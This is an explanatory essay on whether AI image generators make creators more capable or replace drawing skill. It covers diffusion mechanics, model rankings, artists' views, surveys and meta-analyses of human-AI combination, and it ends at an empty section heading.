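# Do AI image generators make human creators more capable, or replace the creative skill itself?

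## What does an image generator do, and what does drawing skill consist of?

An image generator makes pictures from a text description, a sketch or another picture. The user types a written instruction, called a prompt, and gets a finished picture within seconds or minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone.

Some creators and researchers hold that an image generator makes people more capable by extending what they can do, much as the camera did. Others hold that the machine now has the skill and the person only requests a picture. The two sides often argue about different things, because what someone can do is separate from what they can obtain from a system. A better picture doesn't by itself prove that the person has become more capable.

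The public argument dates from 2022, when DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made text-to-image generation available to anyone with an internet connection. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus et al., 2025) cites a news report from that year for the claim that "art is dead". *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024) describes an earlier case, in which the painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead when he saw an early demonstration of photography.

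### How a diffusion model makes a picture

In 2016, an early attempt to turn text into pictures produced an image of a green school bus 32 pixels wide and 32 high, about the size of a desktop icon. Oppenlaender dates the take-off of text-to-image generation to January 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a neural network trained on a huge number of web images and their accompanying text. Programmers outside the company soon found that CLIP could guide an image-generating network to produce a picture matching a sentence. The image-generating networks of the time were of an older type that diffusion models later displaced. Most current generators are diffusion models or developed from them.

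A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. Training goes roughly like this. The program takes a captioned photograph, say of a heron standing in reeds, and adds random speckle to it, like the snow on an untuned television. The amount varies from barely visible to total. The network receives the spoiled image, the caption and the noise level, and has to estimate the speckle. The program compares that estimate with the noise it really added, then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly so that the next estimate will be closer. In symbols, if $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ the noise and $a$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the picture survives, the spoiled image is

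$$x = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$$

and training reduces the average squared difference between $\epsilon$ and the network's estimate of it.

When the noise is heavy, the network can separate a heron from it only by having learned what pictures captioned "heron" tend to look like, down to the length of the legs and the way light falls on water. The generator's apparent skill at drawing comes from learning such patterns, since nobody programs in a definition of a heron or the rules of perspective.

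To make a new picture, the program runs the cleaning process with no photograph underneath. Suppose the prompt is "an old woman mending a fishing net on a harbour wall, ink and watercolour". In Stable Diffusion, whose working Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, describe in outline, the steps are these:

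1. A text encoder cuts the prompt into tokens, which are roughly words, and turns them into lists of numbers. Some models accept only about 75 tokens.
2. The seed, a single number, fixes the random noise that fills the starting grid. The same prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture again. Another seed gives another old woman on another wall.
3. The network estimates the noise in the grid, taking the prompt into account, and the program removes part of it.
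4. The program repeats this some twenty to fifty times. Early passes settle the large masses, such as a dark figure against a pale band that will become the sea. Later passes bring out the mesh of the net and the lines of the face.
5. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, so a last network expands the result to full size.

The pull of the text is adjustable. At each pass the network makes one estimate of the noise with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

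$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

At $w = 1$ the program uses the prompted estimate unchanged. Higher values make the picture follow the words more closely but reduce variety, and very high ones tend to give harsh, over-coloured results. Users know $w$ as the guidance or CFG value (for "classifier-free guidance"). In the davidyat.es essay *The universal translator*, a programmer who has used these tools since Stable Diffusion came out complains that the leading commercial products have no equivalent of the old controls over seed, guidance and sampler (the method for stepping from a noisier grid to a cleaner one). The programmer thinks the big companies want a simple interface for a mass market and do not treat images as a priority. The strongest models can therefore offer users the fewest settings.

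The harbour prompt also leaves out many details, such as which hand holds the needle, where the wall cuts the frame, how low the sun is and whether a boat lies behind the woman. The model fills these in using patterns from its training pictures and a random seed. A longer prompt can specify more, but Oppenlaender points out that no one can describe a picture in every minute detail. A term meant for one object may also affect the style of the whole picture or appear in it as lettering. The user then settles for something good enough, abandons the picture they had in mind, or finds that the mismatch has given them a better idea.

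### The generators of late 2026

Image generators are usually ranked by blind vote. People see two pictures made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, without knowing which system made which. The wins and losses are then converted into a rating, as in chess. In the "Art" category of Arena (2026), OpenAI held the top places on 29 November. Its GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had 1,422 points and its newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, at a medium quality setting, had 1,418, effectively a tie. The best models from the next companies were Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 (1,376), Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (1,331), ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 (1,307), Reve 2.1 (1,295) and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 (1,274). Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 ranked first among open models, which users can download and run themselves.

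Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* also ranked an OpenAI model first in September 2026. It still scores models from 2022, so it gives some idea of how much generators have improved. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 1,195, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, scored 455. By the usual formula for such ratings, a gap of 740 points means that voters would prefer the newer model's picture about 99 times in 100. Research done on generators in 2022 or 2023 therefore used much weaker models.

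Midjourney's current version, V8.2, is hard to rank because Artificial Analysis scores only older versions, the latest being v7 Alpha from April 2025, at 878 points. Fernandez (2026), in *Meilleurs générateurs d'images par IA*, a buyer's guide from a Paris web agency, recommends V8.2 for art direction but notes that it has no comparable controlled score. Blind votes also measure only which of two pictures strangers prefer. An illustrator would want to know how closely a picture matches what a particular person had in mind, which these votes do not measure.

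Some of the leading systems do not rely on diffusion alone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as a native part of GPT-4o, the general model that also handled text and sound. According to the addendum, the new generator is autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model builds its output as a sequence, predicting each piece from the pieces before it, which is how chatbots write sentences.

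GPT-4o's image generator may still use diffusion. One of OpenAI's sample images for the launch is a photorealistic picture of a whiteboard, with a diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to diffusion and then to pixels, though this is at most a hint. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported that the best guesses at the time were a rough autoregressive first pass, which a diffusion model then finishes. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* makes the same distinction between GPT-4o and the diffusion systems, but warns that its analysis rests on assumptions and observations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data and safety checks but not the architecture. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image models as "built on Gemini", Google's general-purpose model, but does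 not specify how they generate images.

A language model now interprets the prompt, which matters more to a person with a picture in mind than the exact mix of methods. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) describes a "Thinking" mode in which the system researches the web and plans a layout, as an illustrator would in thumbnail sketches. The software also accepts more input from the person than it used to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announces a way to draw a rough guide by hand and pin comments to parts of a picture.

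### The parts of drawing skill

An illustrator drawing the same harbour scene does several different things, and people who say "she can draw" usually mean all of them.

An artist has to see accurately. A forearm that points towards the viewer takes up far less of the page than people expect, and beginners tend to draw the arm they know about rather than the shape in front of them. She also has to conceive the picture, which means deciding that the woman in it is old and the net far too big for her. She has to compose it, choosing where the figure sits in the frame and what the eye meets first, and then execute it by hand. As she draws, she judges and corrects her work, noticing that the head is too large and rubbing it out. With a pencil she does this every few seconds, so it is hard to separate from the drawing.

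Drawing skill consists mostly of execution skill and conceptual skill. Execution skill is the ability to put an intended image on paper or screen by hand, which includes handling line, proportion, perspective, light and colour. Conceptual skill is the ability to decide what a picture should show and how, both before and while making it.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that drawing takes more than a trained hand. In 2001 the psychologist Aaron Kozbelt compared art students with students of other subjects on tests of drawing and visual perception. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, who call the study formative, the art students drew better copies and also did better on tasks that involved no hand movement, only looking and reasoning about shapes in space. Kozbelt concluded that artists develop a specialised way of analysing the structure of objects through long experience of planning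 and making pictures.

In later experiments reviewed by Eisenmann and colleagues, artists had better visual memory than non-artists and were better at taking in a scene, selecting what matters in it and processing local detail. This advantage carried over to some more general visual tasks but not to logic, arithmetic or verbal tasks, so it is unlikely that the artists were just brighter or more diligent.

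Comparing art students with everyone else cannot show whether training taught the students to see more accurately or whether people who already see accurately go to art school. The classic tests also require faithful copies and often discourage invention, to measure accuracy cleanly. They therefore provide good evidence about seeing and copying, but little about conceiving a picture. On the latter, Eisenmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which artists produced more distant ideas than scientists in free association.

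Imagining a picture and drawing it do come apart in the laboratory. Rondini and colleagues gave visual artists and non-artists twelve abstract shapes and asked them to form mental images from each, list what they had imagined, choose one and draw it on paper. Because the ideas existed as a list before anyone picked up a pencil, the researchers could also put a person's idea into a prompt and leave the drawing to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who types a prompt makes the same cut. Eisenmann and colleagues put it in terms of measurement: a drawing test captures visual thinking and hand control together, while a prompting test captures visual thinking together with the ability to express it in words. (Whether artists keep their lead under those conditions is a question for experiments comparing them with laypeople.)

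Set beside the generator's steps, the parts of drawing divide up as follows.

| Part of drawing | What the generator does | What the person does | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing accurately | Supplies typical proportions and light from its training; can work from a reference photo | Notices where the picture departs from the real subject | Shared |
| Conceiving the picture | Fills in whatever the prompt omits | Decides on the subject and the point of the picture | Mostly the person |
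| Composing it | Arranges the frame, sometimes after planning a layout | Asks for changes or supplies a sketch | Shared |
| Executing it by hand | Renders line, tone and colour | Nothing, except when retouching | Machine |
| Judging and correcting it | Redraws on request | Chooses among versions and finds the faults | Person judges, machine redraws |

The row for execution leaves little room for argument, but the others depend on how the person works. Someone who types four words and keeps the first result has left the composition and most of the conception to the machine, and has judged the picture only by not rejecting it. Someone who makes forty versions, rejects thirty-nine and sends the last one back with the hands marked is doing a good deal of what an art director does. This is selection, which means choosing among several generated pictures and judging what is wrong with each. It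 resembles an illustrator stepping back from the easel to check a drawing in progress, except that the person judges a finished picture each time.

Kozbelt's explanation complicates the division in the table. If artists learn to see by planning and making pictures, a beginner who leaves the execution to a generator may also miss the practice that would have taught them to find the faults. If people take up art because they already see well, they lose much less by not drawing. Comparing art students with other students at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is right, and much of the disagreement over replacement depends on the answer.

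## How do creators and researchers describe the effect?

### Ideas without a trained hand

Steve Coulson had wanted to make a comic for years, but he couldn't draw. In 2022 he published *Summer Island*, a 40-page folk-horror story about a festival for a sea god, with AI-generated illustrations in a consistent style. In BBC Science Focus's *AI image generators will help artists, not replace them*, he said he had tweaked a few things in Photoshop but that otherwise "what you see here is basically what you get". Coulson had the conceptual skill, and the generator supplied the execution skill he lacked.

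People who welcome AI image generators think that drawing ability was always a poor way to decide who gets to tell stories in pictures. Learning to draw takes years, and not everyone has the time, money or health for it. The University of Sydney's *Is using AI to create art cheating?* locates art in intention rather than manual dexterity, and cites Andy Warhol, who conceived paintings and supervised other people making them in his New York loft. Warhol is a good example of an author who did not do the painting himself, but nobody claims that his assistants made him better at painting.

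The artist Claire Silver makes the same case from her experience of illness. According to Creativity Squared, AI removed physical and economic barriers that had kept her from making art. "Taste is the new skill," she writes on her website. Cohen asked her about that line in *CohentheWriter Interviews the AI Art Virtuoso*. In her first week with Artbreeder, a web tool for blending images, she generated 40,000 pictures, and she eventually published one. That is about four pictures a minute around the clock, so she could have given most of them no more than a glance. Still, choosing one picture from 40,000 takes far more selection than an illustrator drawing by hand has to do.

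For blind artists the benefit is less straightforward. Raman and Brady (2024), in *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists*, interviewed six blind artists and asked them to generate images. A blind artist can write a prompt and have the generator make the image, but must still judge whether the result matches the prompt, which is the hardest part to do unaided. *GenAssist* (2023) presents a system that lets blind and low-vision creators examine the details of generated images, so that they can revise the prompt or choose between versions. An unnoticed mistake would matter more to these creators than to sighted artists, because they often meant to use the generated image directly, while sighted artists mostly treated such images as references.

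Disabled artists disagree about all of this. For *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text*, Bennett, Shelby and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten disabled artists who worked in media ranging from leather to sound, including some who deliberately avoid generative AI. In Channel Kindness' *Art Has Always Been Accessible*, a disabled artist who paints, crochets, makes jewellery and directs films rejects the idea that AI is "the only way to make art accessible". These examples refute the claim that disabled people need AI to make art. The interviews do support the smaller claim that some people can now make a kind of picture they couldn't make before, but the samples are too small to show how many.

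### A medium with its own skills

A second group of writers sees the generator as a medium rather than a replacement for the artist's hand. In *Art and the science of generative AI*, written for the journal *Science*, Epstein, Hertzmann and twelve colleagues (2023) call it "a new medium with its own distinct affordances", meaning that it makes some things easy that older media made hard, and the reverse. They compare it with digital sampling, which critics called the end of music but which helped produce hip hop and drum'n'bass. The article discloses that two of the fourteen work for Adobe, which sells image generators, but it also predicts that generators will threaten existing jobs in the short term, and it names illustration and stock photography among the trades they could displace.

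If the generator is a medium, people should be able to use it well or badly. In *Prompting AI Art*, Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen (2023) looked for such a skill in 227 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected the data in May and June 2022, when hardly anyone had used a generator.

In the first study, 52 participants rated prompts and pictures separately, and they could tell which prompts would lead to good pictures. In the second, 125 participants each wrote three prompts for a digital artwork without seeing the resulting images. They described scenes vividly ("Dragon on the tower of a castle in a storm") but hardly ever specified a style, a technique or an artist. Only one person deliberately used a keyword that regular users of generators relied on at the time. Fifty of them later returned, saw five images for each of their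 prompts, and rewrote the prompts to get better artworks. The researchers judged a third of the new sets better, about half the same and 15% worse. They concluded that prompting is a skill people have to learn.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Participants had one attempt and one revision, with no teaching, which is too little for most people to get better at anything, and Oppenlaender and colleagues themselves ask whether prompting is a skill at all. The knowledge their participants lacked was also specific to the image generators of 2022. Users had found that adding phrases like "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a portfolio site for professional artists) made pictures look more polished. Later models needed fewer such tricks, and Oppenlaender and colleagues report that the head of Midjourney advised people not to put much effort into learning them. They call prompting "a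 perishable skill with a short shelf life", whereas a watercolourist's knowledge of wet paper stays useful when the supplies change.

Creators and researchers describe serious users treating the first image as only a starting point. These users then control a pose or an outline with an add-on program, regenerate one part of the picture, clean up a face, or enlarge the image and repair the flaws this introduces. The work takes practice, and much of it resembles ordinary retouching.

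Easier tools also have drawbacks for their users. Oppenlaender, in his chapter on the practices around text-to-image generation, reports complaints from AI artists that it was becoming "too easy". He suggests that when a system requires very little effort, users won't feel that they own the image, and it will seem like something retrieved from a ready-made collection. So as generators get better at interpreting plain sentences, prompting requires less of the skill that made it look like a craft in 2022.

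### How far the camera comparison goes

Defenders of generators nearly always bring up photography, and the comparison deserves a proper test because so much hangs on it.

The camera took over the job of accurately recording how things look, which had been much of what people paid painters to do. Portrait painting suffered most. In the longer version of the *Science* article, Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues (2023) note that photography largely replaced portrait painting, and that portraitists and postcard painters lost work, at least in the short term. Painting survived as an art by moving away from realism, towards Impressionism and modern art.

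The photographer still had to decide where to stand, what to leave out of the frame, when to press the shutter, which lens and light to use, and which negative to print. *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024) describes how photographers learn this by shooting one subject at many settings and then studying the contact sheet, a print that shows every frame on the film in miniature. It describes the same quick cycle of trial and inspection in AI image-making, where someone may go through thousands of versions to get one worth exhibiting. The photographer and the user of a generator are alike in that both leave the rendering to a machine and do much of their work by choosing.

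Photographers and people who use image generators have different means of control, though. A photographer can step to the left to reveal a boat hidden behind a woman on a harbour wall, and can predict the result. Someone who types "show the boat" will get a boat, but it might not be the same one, and the wall might change too. In his talk *a medium that thinks*, the media theorist Lev Manovich argues that because AI works by prediction from patterns in existing pictures, it offers ease and variety but less precise control over details. He doesn't expect engineers to remove this limitation. That may be too strong, since current tools also accept hand-drawn guides and comments pinned to parts of a picture, which specify details that words leave open.

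*Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with the UnReality Camera, which looks and works like a Polaroid but contains an image generator. The user points it at something and speaks, and it prints an image that blends the scene with the words. Users described the process as co-creation with the AI. They pointed and pressed as a photographer does, but had less control over the result. Those who had a specific picture in mind felt this loss of control, while those with looser expectations enjoyed the surprises.

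A camera also needs a physical subject, so in 1860 it posed little threat to people who drew dragons for a living, and painters who wanted to get away from it could paint what it couldn't record. Image generators can produce both dragons and passable Impressionism. The history of photography is reassuring mainly because painters had other kinds of work to turn to, and writers who cite it seldom specify what illustrators should turn to now.

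The artist Molly Crabapple also distinguishes image generators from cameras by their training data. "Cameras aren't built on paintings," she told Document Journal (2023), adding that the camera's inventors had not taken living artists' work to build it. Epstein and Hertzmann accept this difference, writing that AI image generation, unlike earlier disruptions, relies on data that people made. The difference affects who deserves credit and payment, but not whether Coulson can do more than he could before.

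### The craft and the living

Crabapple had made the case against generators in a December 2022 op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It's starting now*. She compared them to the self-acting spinning mule, a machine that British factory owners commissioned in 1825 to break the power of striking textile workers. She admitted that the generators of 2022 drew too many fingers, but said they were already good enough for the book covers and editorial pictures that many illustrators live on. They also worked faster and more cheaply than any human could, producing images in minutes for a few dollars or nothing. She expected a tiny elite of artists to survive, with their work as a status symbol, while the rest could be left with the job of "taking weird protrusions off AI-generated noses".

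This argument is about price, and it would hold even if generated pictures were worse than drawn ones. Crabapple also makes an argument unrelated to money. People who sell AI had told her that artists could use it to automate their work, and she thinks they misunderstand why anyone draws. "Art is not scrubbing toilets," she writes. She argues that artists want to do the work, and a machine that does it for them takes away what they valued. Better output or higher sales would not answer this objection. But it depends on which part of the work someone loves, and Coulson evidently loved the story and could do without the inking.

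Illustrators were still saying much the same in autumn 2026. Axel Scheffler, who draws the Gruffalo, told the BBC in September that the rise of AI images was "worrying" and called them "a breach of copyright". SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) reports that he also thinks they lose their charm next to hand-drawn originals. In TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight ...* (2026), Rob Biddulph, Illustrator of the Year at the 2025 British Book Awards, complained about the AI posters he keeps seeing in shops and cafes. He finds "a sort of soullessness" in them and is sad that people settle for it.

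Angelos (2026), in *Ester Pazur on being a 'pessimist', the power of stop-motion*, reports that the stop-motion animator Ester Pazur lost commissions to AI and responded by posting hand-drawn work online, where she found like-minded people. Joseph Clark, an animation director, keeps AI out of his studio and made a protest film on the subject that went viral in the summer of 2026. Cowan (2026), in *Joseph Clark on why he's keeping AI out of Oh Studio*, describes the worry that clients will ask "why bother paying an expert?" if anyone can make anything with a click. A few cases like these show that some creators lose work to AI, but surveys and market data are needed to show how often.

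Some generated pictures don't replace anyone's work. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, in Nautilus' *How AI Can Prompt Your Inner Artist* (2023), points out that most novels have no illustrations beyond the cover, and that by one estimate fully illustrating a book can cost up to $10,000. Cheap generated pictures could illustrate books that would otherwise have none. Davies also accepts that illustrators will lose jobs, which he regards as creative destruction, the economists' term for old trades giving way to more productive ones. He says he sympathises with the artists, but his argument includes nothing that would help them.

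### Client or maker

In *The AI Artist Paradox*, Heydon Pickering (2026), a British web designer and writer, denies that the person at the keyboard is an artist of any kind. He doesn't try to settle whether image generators are intelligent, because he thinks the user loses either way:

1. Either the generator exercises agency or it does not.
2. If it does not, the prompt merely sets off a process that other people designed. The generator is then the artwork, its builders are the artists, and the user is a consumer.
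3. If it does, the generator is doing the creative work. It is then the artist, and the user is a commissioner or curator.
4. So the user is not the artist.

The problem is in step 2. A camera has no agency and engineers designed every part of it, yet nobody credits them with the photographs. Pickering treats generators differently because, he argues, a prompt is no more than a seed number, a starting point for somebody else's process. But a new seed changes the harbour picture in ways nobody could have predicted, while if the user changes "old woman" to "small boy", a small boy appears because the user wanted one. The prompt, unlike the seed, carries an intention into the picture, and that intention is the user's, since the builders never thought of a harbour.

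The important question is how much of the picture follows from the user's decisions, and knowing that a tool lacks agency doesn't answer it. Epstein and colleagues propose a standard called meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. The system must be able to incorporate a person's intent and be predictable enough for them to learn what their actions will lead to. The person can then answer for the result and leave a recognisable mark on it.

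Step 3 also has a weakness. Another agent's involvement doesn't rule out authorship, since actors have agency and a film can still be its director's work. Pickering could correctly reply that the director hasn't acted in the film. The best answer to his dilemma therefore supports giving the user something like a director's credit, but doesn't support a claim that the user drew anything.

It doesn't do this for every user, either. Pickering's word "consumer" seems fair for someone who types four words and keeps the first result. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) disputes the US Copyright Office's comparison of users to clients who commission an artist, arguing that users of generators control the end result and clients don't. But a client can send an illustrator a sketch, demand forty revisions and have final approval, and still not have illustrated the book. The number of rounds proves little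 if each consists of "try again". Whether someone made the image depends on what they decided in those rounds, which is also the issue in the writer Ted Chiang's argument that art consists of choices and in the rulings on copyright.

Davies likes these tools, but his view is close to Pickering's. He once painted a series of pictures based on Pac-Man, was fairly proud of them, and sold most. Then he asked Midjourney for a "demonic Pac-Man" and in under a minute had four images that he calls better "than probably anything I will ever create myself". He suggests that the user becomes "not an artist, perhaps, but an art director" of a personal collection, and he doesn't conclude that he has become a better painter.

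### Two surveys of working artists

Essays and interviews come from people who want to share their views, so they are a poor guide to what most artists think. Two surveys from 2026 included more people, and their results at first seem very different.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. They included anyone who had earned any income from visual art, and three quarters of those who answered a question about their main source of income made their living mainly from it. Thirty-five came through flyers at a professional convention or through artists whom the first author trusted. The other 343 answered calls on social media and had to supply evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the survey. Participants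 were not paid, and the questionnaire covered their use of generative AI, attitudes to it, experiences at work, effects on their careers, and personal background, mostly through rating scales with room for comments.

Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, including 92% who disliked it strongly. In their work, 85% never used it in any form and 88% never used image generators. One illustrator stopped using Midjourney after learning that its makers had used artists' pictures without permission, and another said the tools had "consistently failed to produce useable results". Still, 45% came across generated images in their practice every day, and one 3D artist said clients sent them as a starting point for the job. About a third each reported that bosses or clients encouraged the use of AI, discouraged it, or did neither. 80% believed that they were competing with generative AI.

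Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Adobe sorts them into four groups by their use of AI and attitude towards it: "AI Champions" (25%), "Enthusiastic Converts" (24%), a "Pragmatic Middle" (41%) and "Deliberate Skeptics" (10%). Illustrators were among the most cautious, but 42% of US illustrators were excited about AI, a quarter were sceptical or against it, and 34% used it daily.

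Adobe sells Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, so it profits when creative people adopt AI. Its staff designed the questionnaire, although an outside firm did the fieldwork. The report describes the undecided middle group as "still reachable," which is sales language. Adobe also ended the survey early for anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI and excluded them from the results.

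The questions could explain part of the gap between the surveys. Adobe asked about AI in general, for tasks that include research and file organisation, so an illustrator who used it every day only to organise files could count as a daily user. But that can't explain much, because 85% of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey used no generative AI at work. Recruitment probably explains more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey announced as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong and negative views, and most of their respondents came through online networks around the first author, who is also a professional illustrator. Neither survey used a random sample, and the typical illustrator is likely to be less hostile to AI than Jiang's respondents and less keen on it than Adobe's.

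Both found support for requiring artists' consent, which is more telling given who paid for the second. Among illustrators in Adobe's survey, 48% strongly agreed that companies should not train AI models on artists' work without permission, the highest share of any role. Of the Pragmatic Middle, who mostly use AI every week, 92% agreed. Adobe also found less excitement among US professionals aged 18 to 24 (39%) than among those aged 25 to 34 (54%). "I enjoy learning through mistakes, and AI often skips that process," one of the younger respondents said.

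### One comic, several questions

Much of this disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose Coulson, Crabapple, Pickering and a comics reviewer all look at *Summer Island*. The reviewer would want to know whether the pictures are good, and could decide without knowing how Coulson made them. BBC Science Focus called the comic beautiful.

Crabapple would ask who didn't get paid. In this case, perhaps no one lost out, because Coulson had gone for years without making the comic and might never have hired an artist. But the next publisher with a horror story and a small budget might well have hired one. Pickering would ask whose work the comic is. On that question he contradicts the people who speak of a new medium, because they disagree about how much a person must decide before the result is theirs.

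None of them has yet asked about Coulson himself. He got the comic he had waited years for, which is worth something to him. He may have learned a lot about pacing a story over forty pages, or nothing at all. The finished pages don't show which, and they give no reason to think he could now draw a page himself.

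## What would count as a person becoming more capable?

To find out what Coulson gained from his generator, a researcher would need scores for several pictures of the same scene. Coulson would first draw it by hand, before ever using a generator (H, his unaided ability). The researcher would paste the written brief into the generator and keep the first result (A, the machine-only output). Coulson would then make the picture with the generator's help (HA, the assisted output). After a year of working that way, he would draw the scene by hand again (H′). Judges would score all the pictures on one scale without knowing how each was made.

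The table shows two cases with invented scores out of 100. A beginner has H = 30 at the start and H′ = 30 a year later, while a professional illustrator scores 80 both times. The generator alone scores 70. With its help, the beginner reaches 68 and the illustrator 88.

| Measure | Formula | Beginner (invented) | Illustrator (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted gain | HA − H | 68 − 30 = 38 | 88 − 80 = 8 |
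| Human contribution | HA − A | 68 − 70 = −2 | 88 − 70 = 18 |
| Synergy | HA − the larger of H and A | 68 − 70 = −2 | 88 − 80 = 8 |
| Retained gain | H′ − H | 30 − 30 = 0 | 80 − 80 = 0 |

The beginner's pictures are 38 points better, and all of that comes from the machine. The generator would have scored two points more without her, perhaps because she insisted on moving the old woman to the dead centre of the frame. Take it away and she draws as she did a year ago. A little algebra shows how this can happen:

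$$HA - H = (A - H) + (HA - A)$$

Assisted gain is the machine's lead over the person plus whatever the person adds to the machine. For the beginner that is 40 − 2, and for the illustrator it is −10 + 18. A study that reported only assisted gain would find that the generator helped the beginner nearly five times as much. That would be true, but it would miss the fact that only the illustrator made the generator's picture any better. (Synergy always equals the smaller of assisted gain and human contribution, so it is harder to achieve than either.)

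Coulson and Silver describe assisted gain when they say they can make things they couldn't make before. Some researchers call the generator a medium with its own skills, which is true only if human contribution is positive, and larger for practised users than for new ones. Pickering thinks that contribution is close to nothing. Anyone who describes AI as a creative partner is promising synergy. A drawing teacher who talks about getting better means retained gain, and the young professional in Adobe's survey who said that AI skips learning through mistakes was worried about it too. Crabapple's argument about pay doesn't depend on any of these four measures, because a publisher only has to find the AI's unaided work (A) good enough for the price.

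The results also depend on what the judges mark. Strangers scoring general appeal may rate the machine-only picture very highly. If Coulson marks the pictures himself by how closely they match the comic in his head, A will probably drop, because the generator had only the brief to go on. His contribution then rises, although the pictures are the same. If the researcher writes the brief, the researcher has already decided what to draw, so the scores leave out much of the conceptual skill that defenders of generators care about most.

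Retained gain also needs a comparison group. A beginner who spent the year drawing without a generator might have gone from 30 to 45. The beginner in the table would then be 15 points behind, even though she has lost no skill. Deskilling includes both losing a skill and failing to acquire it, and H′ − H alone detects only the loss.

### What the experiments have measured

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so they could calculate the first three measures. They call assisted gain "human augmentation" and human contribution "AI augmentation". They have no name for retained gain because they didn't look at what people could do afterwards.

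The comparison across tasks uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | All tasks | Creation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted gain | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Human contribution | 0.30 (could be chance) | 1.07 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | 0.19 (could be chance) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

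Creation tasks, which have open-ended answers, look more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a good artistic image needs an idea, which the person has, and a fair amount of routine detail, which the machine can fill in. But only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and many of the AI systems were weak. The combination beat the AI by far more than it beat the person, which suggests that the AI alone usually did worse than the person alone. The human contribution of 1.07 over the systems of 2020 to 2023 therefore can't be used to estimate how much a person would add to a generator of late 2026.

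The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Synergy was 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. One team used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, which makes the pattern easy to see. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If the same holds for pictures, the illustrator in the table should gain from overriding the generator's choices, and the beginner should do better by mostly accepting them. But these tasks had right answers, whereas a beginner may have good reasons for wanting a picture that the judges like less.

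The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. Making *Summer Island* may well be one, because Coulson couldn't draw it and the generators of 2022 couldn't have plotted forty pages.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating version of the same three researchers' earlier work. It uses AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, covers only generative AI, and shares almost no experiments with the original. By 26 October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Assisted gain was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, so the better technology had not improved combinations relative to the stronger partner. On creation tasks, people and AI scored about the same when each worked alone. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but this comparison was exploratory, and other features of those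 experiments might explain the result.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can calculate human contribution or synergy, so a large improvement could be like the illustrator's or the beginner's. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their estimates don't establish any effect on learning or keeping a skill.

The same gap affects *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, mostly on writing and coming up with ideas. AI and unaided people were about equally creative (g = −0.05), and people with AI did somewhat better than people without it (g = 0.27). The paper concludes that AI can support human creativity rather than replace it. The 0.27 gain is evidence of support, but it can't rule out replacement, because assisted gain can be large even when the person adds nothing.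 Ideas produced with AI were also much less varied (g = −0.86). None of the four measures would detect this, since each person's work can improve while everyone's work grows more alike.

Synergy does sometimes occur in creative work. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word. They earned points for guesses close to it in meaning, and each could see the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people and AI beat both all-human and all-AI groups. The game was somewhat open-ended, but it had a target that the scoring could guide everyone towards, and an illustrator with a blank page has no such target.

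### The abacus and the calculator

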